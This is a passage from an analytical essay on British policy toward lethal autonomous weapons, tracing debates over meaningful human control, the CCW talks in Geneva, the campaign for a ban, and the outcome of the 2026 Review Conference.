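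The reference to the lifecycle matters most for control. People are involved in a weapon when they design it, test it, write its rules and decide where to send it. This involvement is valuable, but a weapon could have plenty of it and still carry out attacks that no human had considered. Unlike the ministry's phrase, Article 36's test applies to each attack.

There is a reasonable case for the ministry's flexibility. A gun defending a ship from missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town, and requiring a human to approve every shot would make the gun useless. But officers need to know what a given context requires. In September 2022 a member of the Lords asked how the ministry would expand on the phrase to give them guidance on which weapons and uses were acceptable, in a question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022). According to a transcript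 published by UK Parliament, a witness to the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems thought the concept might gain some support abroad but said the work of deciding what it meant "has yet to be done".

By the time the committee reported in December 2023, the government opposed having any definition, arguing that a narrow one could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks. The peers disagreed. According to UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, they found that other states had managed with flexible definitions that did not depend on a particular technology, and recommended that Britain adopt working definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons. One witness had offered UK Parliament a version of the usual definition, a weapon that "selects and applies force to targets without human intervention". New inventions would not easily make this definition obsolete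 because it does not mention a particular technology.

The peers had the better argument. Definitions can become outdated, as the ministry's earlier one did, but the remedy is to define weapons by function. According to Computer Weekly, the government replied to the committee's call to "proceed with caution" by saying that caution was already built into its whole approach.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

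Ministers have kept the 2022 formula. Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems* reports that when the defence minister Luke Pollard was asked in June 2025 what the government was doing to prevent harm from autonomous weapons, he said Britain would adhere to its legal obligations and the values of its society. Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 answer in which he wrote that AI in targeting did not reduce the need for "robust human judgement" and that nobody could delegate responsibility for using force to a machine. Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026) records him as saying in April that the ministry "explicitly rules out" autonomous capabilities without context-appropriate human involvement. That is firmer than having no current intention, but what it rules out still depends on the meaning of context-appropriate human involvement, which is undefined.

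Meanwhile, the ministry is building a Digital Targeting Web to link sensors, commanders and weapons. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes a hypothetical case in which enemy drones slip past a warship on their way to a British island base. Software passes a preliminary identification to a headquarters, where human "deciders" confirm the threat. Humans are in the loop here, but whether their control is meaningful would depend on how much time they have to decide and whether they can see anything that the software has not already interpreted.

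British spending on autonomous systems is also growing. Cole and Wilkinson put planned spending at more than $6.6 billion by 2030, and they call for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the armed forces use AI. Omand and his fellow signatories asked for similar transparency in 2014.

Omand no longer holds to the letter's central demand from 2014, that humans keep meaningful control over individual attacks. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an essay for Engelsberg Ideas adapted from a talk in June 2026, he argues that fighting has become too fast for a human to make each decision. He thinks people should move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they set the rules in advance, watch the system and step in if something goes wrong. Commanders would give the machine numerical weights for military gain and civilian harm, and the commander who set the weights would answer for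 its mistakes. He wants weapons under "meaningful human authority, although not individual human decision".

The government's formula could allow this machine, since a human would be involved in designing, instructing and supervising it. Omand's main example is a British or French warship with seconds to respond to a swarm of drones. The ship's defence would be similar to the Phalanx, and Article 36's test might well allow it too, because the crew knows what is around the ship and can treat the swarm as one attack. The example is a much weaker justification for a weapon that searches for targets over land for hours, because a person often has time to look at the target. When there are only seconds to respond, a supervisor on the loop has no more time to notice and stop a mistake than an operator would have had to make the decision.

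## The call for international norms, the Geneva talks and the campaign for a ban

A British rule about human control binds only British forces. The commission expected other governments to be less careful, so it asked Britain to take a leading role in the CCW talks in Geneva and help write rules that other countries would also follow.

### How the commission worded its recommendation

The commission's documents differ on what the talks should produce. The passage of the report archived by News Sniffer calls for consensus around "a set of norms to regulate, if not ban, LAWS". The press release in BATTLESPACE Updates urges Britain to lead efforts towards "an effective ban". The University of Birmingham's web page on the report has nearly the same text as the press release, but there the commission only encourages Britain to help secure a "widely endorsed international normative framework".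 UNA-UK's list of the report's recommendations has the mildest version, in which Britain would encourage discussions on regulating these weapons.

These wordings would require different things of a state that already owns an autonomous weapon, such as Israel with its radar-seeking Harpy. If states agreed to regulate LAWS, Israel could keep the Harpy but would have to accept limits on it, perhaps using it only away from towns and for short patrols. States could set such norms in a treaty or a non-binding code of conduct.

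An effective ban would require states to stop developing, buying and using LAWS. Israel would have to scrap the Harpy or rebuild it so that a person approved each target. Governments would first have to agree on what they were banning, then find a way to verify compliance. Verification would be difficult because a software change can make a piloted aircraft autonomous, and an inspector may see no difference from the outside. The word "effective" also suggests that the leading military powers would have to join, since a ban would achieve little if it bound only countries without the weapons.

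A "normative framework" might require very little of governments. They could endorse a list of principles without signing a treaty or giving up any weapons, and the framework could still be "widely endorsed" if some governments refused.

The commission's members wanted at least some limits on autonomous weapons, whether binding or non-binding, and were open to a ban. The report's own wording is the best guide to what they agreed. The press release was firmer, both on this point and on whether a lawful autonomous weapon was possible.

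### The case for a shared rule, and its weakness

The commission wanted an international rule because some states would ignore Britain's example if it simply held back, and because autonomous weapons promised such an advantage in air combat that governments would be tempted to build them. A government might prefer a world without these weapons but still build them because it feared facing an enemy that had them. A British promise would not reduce that fear, but an international agreement might if each government trusted the others to keep it.

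But the more useful the weapons are, the fewer governments will agree to give them up. Supporters of a ban often cite the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed a weapon before any army had used it. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined that protocol by May 2026. Armies could give up blinding lasers easily because they had plenty of other ways to stop an enemy soldier. They would lose much more by giving up a weapon that reacts faster than any human crew.

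The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a closer comparison, because armies did value landmines. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia. The treaty has still done a great deal of good, since most countries stopped buying mines and the trade in them shrank. So a norm can be worth having even if some powerful states ignore it, but it would be less help to a British soldier facing one of those states' armies, which is the situation that worried the commission.

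### The campaign and the government

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London in April 2013. Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition, and Article 36 was among its founders. Several of its members had worked for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) after talks inside it failed to produce a ban. The campaign wanted a treaty, backed by national laws, to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before armies came to depend on them.

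A month later Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a more modest proposal. He asked each state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing and using such weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework. Britain opposed this at the UN Human Rights Council.

The Labour MP Nia Griffith pressed the government in the Commons on 17 June 2013 to support a moratorium. Alistair Burt, the Foreign Office minister who replied, said that Britain had no plans to develop lethal autonomous robots but did not intend to turn that policy into a formal moratorium. He thought existing international humanitarian law was enough to regulate them. Britain was already refraining from developing these weapons, as the commission would later want, but declined to make a commitment that other countries could hold it to.

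The table compares the three positions as they stood between 2013 and 2015.

| | The commission | The campaign | The UK government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Norms "to regulate, if not ban"; an "effective ban" in the press release | A binding treaty and national laws | No new law, because IHL is sufficient |
| Forum | The CCW | The CCW, or another forum if it failed | The CCW |
| Scope | Weapons that make their own targeting and release decisions | Development, production and use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | "Fully autonomous" systems, defined very narrowly |
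| Britain's role | Lead the talks and build consensus | Support a ban and adopt one at home | Take part, and keep its own policy of human control |

The commission's view of the danger was closer to the campaign's than to the government's, and it agreed with the campaign that existing law needed reinforcing. But its method was closer to the government's, as it did not insist on a treaty and was content with a forum in which any state could block the result.

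### The first talks in Geneva

In November 2013 the CCW's members asked France to chair informal talks among experts in Geneva. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the mandate was only to discuss the issues that the new technology raised. The experts could report back but had no authority to draft rules, so the press release overstated the role of the talks when it called them "arms control negotiations".

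Diplomats met in Geneva for four days in May 2014, and specialists briefed them on the technology, ethics, law and military uses of autonomous weapons. Ronald Arkin, who had proposed the "ethical governor", debated Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield and a leading figure in the campaign for a ban. A few states, including Pakistan and Cuba, called for a ban. Most wanted to understand the subject better, and many supported meaningful human control but did not agree on what it meant.

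On 14 November 2014, three weeks after the commission's launch, the CCW's annual meeting agreed to hold another informal discussion the following April, this time for five days and with a German chair. Omand and his fellow signatories had written to the Foreign Secretary nine days earlier. The talks continued, as the commission had hoped, but remained informal.

### How the recommendation was received

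UNA-UK welcomed the recommendation but complained that the British government had not engaged constructively with a recent Human Rights Council panel on armed drones. This made it seem less likely that Britain would take the lead on autonomous drones.

The government's answer to Parliament about the report, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, covered only piloted drones, so it neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

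The Foreign Office gave a clearer reply in April 2015, as the second round of talks opened. It told The Guardian that it saw no need to prohibit the use of LAWS because IHL already regulated them sufficiently. It added that Britain was not developing such weapons and would keep its weapons under human oversight and control.

The commission's legal argument makes this position harder to dismiss. If no machine can ever tell a civilian from a fighter, using one in a town is already illegal, and the government could reasonably ask what a new treaty would add.

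A treaty ban could apply from the design stage, whereas IHL mainly governs how armies use weapons, so a state may spend years developing one before anybody tests its legality in war. IHL also leaves each government to review its own new weapons, and Britain does not publish its reviews. Governments that disagree about what a machine can do will reach different conclusions under the same law, and nobody can settle the dispute. A treaty would replace some of those private judgments with a shared rule. The government's argument is stronger against a sweeping ban, which might outlaw a ship's missile defences as well as autonomous weapons used in towns.

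### From informal talks to a draft text

After a third informal meeting in 2016, the CCW's members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which was open to all of them and first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the full membership endorsed that November. The principles affirm, among other things, that IHL applies fully to these weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review new weapons for legality.

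Those principles arguably fulfilled the university's version of the recommendation, which had the mildest wording. They were new and widely endorsed, and both Russia and the United States accepted them. But they did not prohibit any weapon, and a government could endorse them without changing what it was doing. They did not restrain the imprudent governments that had worried the commission.

In 2023 the CCW gave the GGE a more demanding task. The mandate, reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group was to write the contents of an agreement while leaving open whether it would be a treaty. The Dutch chair used a "rolling text", a draft that the group revised from session to session.

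In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that thought the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes their statement that they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". The group included France, Germany and twelve other NATO members, but not Britain. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* pointed out that Britain had repeatedly named the CCW as its preferred forum but had now declined to support negotiations there. Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 supporters a year later.

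That November, in a paper for the CCW's annual meeting, the United Kingdom (2025) described the GGE's discussions as "constructive and detailed". When an MP asked whether the government supported negotiating a treaty in 2027, the Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty replied, in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament, that the CCW was the appropriate forum because it was "inclusive, expert and consensus based". A sensible argument for this view is that rules accepted by Russia, China and the United States would cover the armies most likely to use these weapons, whereas a treaty without those countries would not. But the argument depends on all three eventually accepting some rules.

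The draft also moved away from Britain's old definition. The December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. This definition does not require the machine to understand its commander's intentions. The final elements, which the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026, exclude weapons for which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time. A drone that patrols a road for six hours and fires at whatever matches its target list would therefore count as autonomous, though the Ministry of Defence could once have called it automated.

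According to 日本時事新聞, the elements call for a responsible human chain of command and suitable limits on a weapon's types of target, duration and area of operation. People should be able to switch the weapon off where feasible, and responsibility for using it cannot pass to the machine. These rules overlap with what Article 36 had wanted since 2013. The ICRC objected that the group had mostly restated general principles and had not agreed on what to prohibit. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was dropped from the final text.

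### The Seventh Review Conference

The GGE's mandate ran out in 2026, so the CCW's members had to decide what would follow it at their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva that November. In August, the campaign, by now called Stop Killer Robots, told governments that it wanted them to agree to negotiate a protocol (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty talks on AI weapons in October. They wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, drafted a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a 2028 deadline (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

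The United States argued for a non-binding document. In a paper dated 4 November it said that governments could update such a document as technology changed and apply it at once, without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. Both advantages are real, but a government can abandon a non-binding document as easily as it can update one. The United States also said, much as Britain had in 2015, that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Its timetable would have produced a first version by the end of 2029.

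Supporters of a treaty were in the majority. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Halfway through the Review Conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

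Those numbers did not decide the matter in the CCW. The most detailed account of the week is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his reporting is openly critical of both countries. He writes that Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though hardly anyone seemed to know what that was, and its supporters then weakened it several times to win over Russia and the United States.

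At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the mention of prohibitions was gone and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate".

The final document, as 日本時事新聞 reports it, confirms that the GGE will draw up an instrument by consensus, again without prejudging its nature, and report to the CCW's annual meeting in 2028. The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. Its report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The conference failed to adopt its own agenda or rules of procedure.

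Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The GGE has made some progress, because it will now write an instrument rather than just its elements. Dropping the word "negotiate" probably matters less than the campaigners' anger suggests, since diplomats who must agree on every line of a text are negotiating whatever they call it. The bigger problem is that Russia or the United States can still refuse a binding protocol in 2028, just as they could have in 2026.

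### What British leadership could have achieved

Britain was not one of the seven states that proposed negotiations, and it had stayed out of Brazil's group the year before. This fell far short of the leading role that the commission recommended. But neither Løvold nor the Associated Press blames Britain for the result in November 2026, and a more active Britain probably would not have changed it. France and Germany had both backed negotiations in 2025, and Russia still refused to accept the word. British diplomats might have had more influence in Washington, though the United States objected to binding rules as such.

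Britain's support would matter more in a process that no single state could block. Governments agreed the landmine and cluster munitions treaties that way, and Britain joined both. Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons will now have to do the same. The treaty would then contain real prohibitions, but the United States, Russia and China would probably not join, at least at first. The commission did not have to face that trade-off in 2014, when the Geneva talks were six months old. It recommended the CCW, where the governments it feared would be imprudent could veto the rules meant to restrain them.
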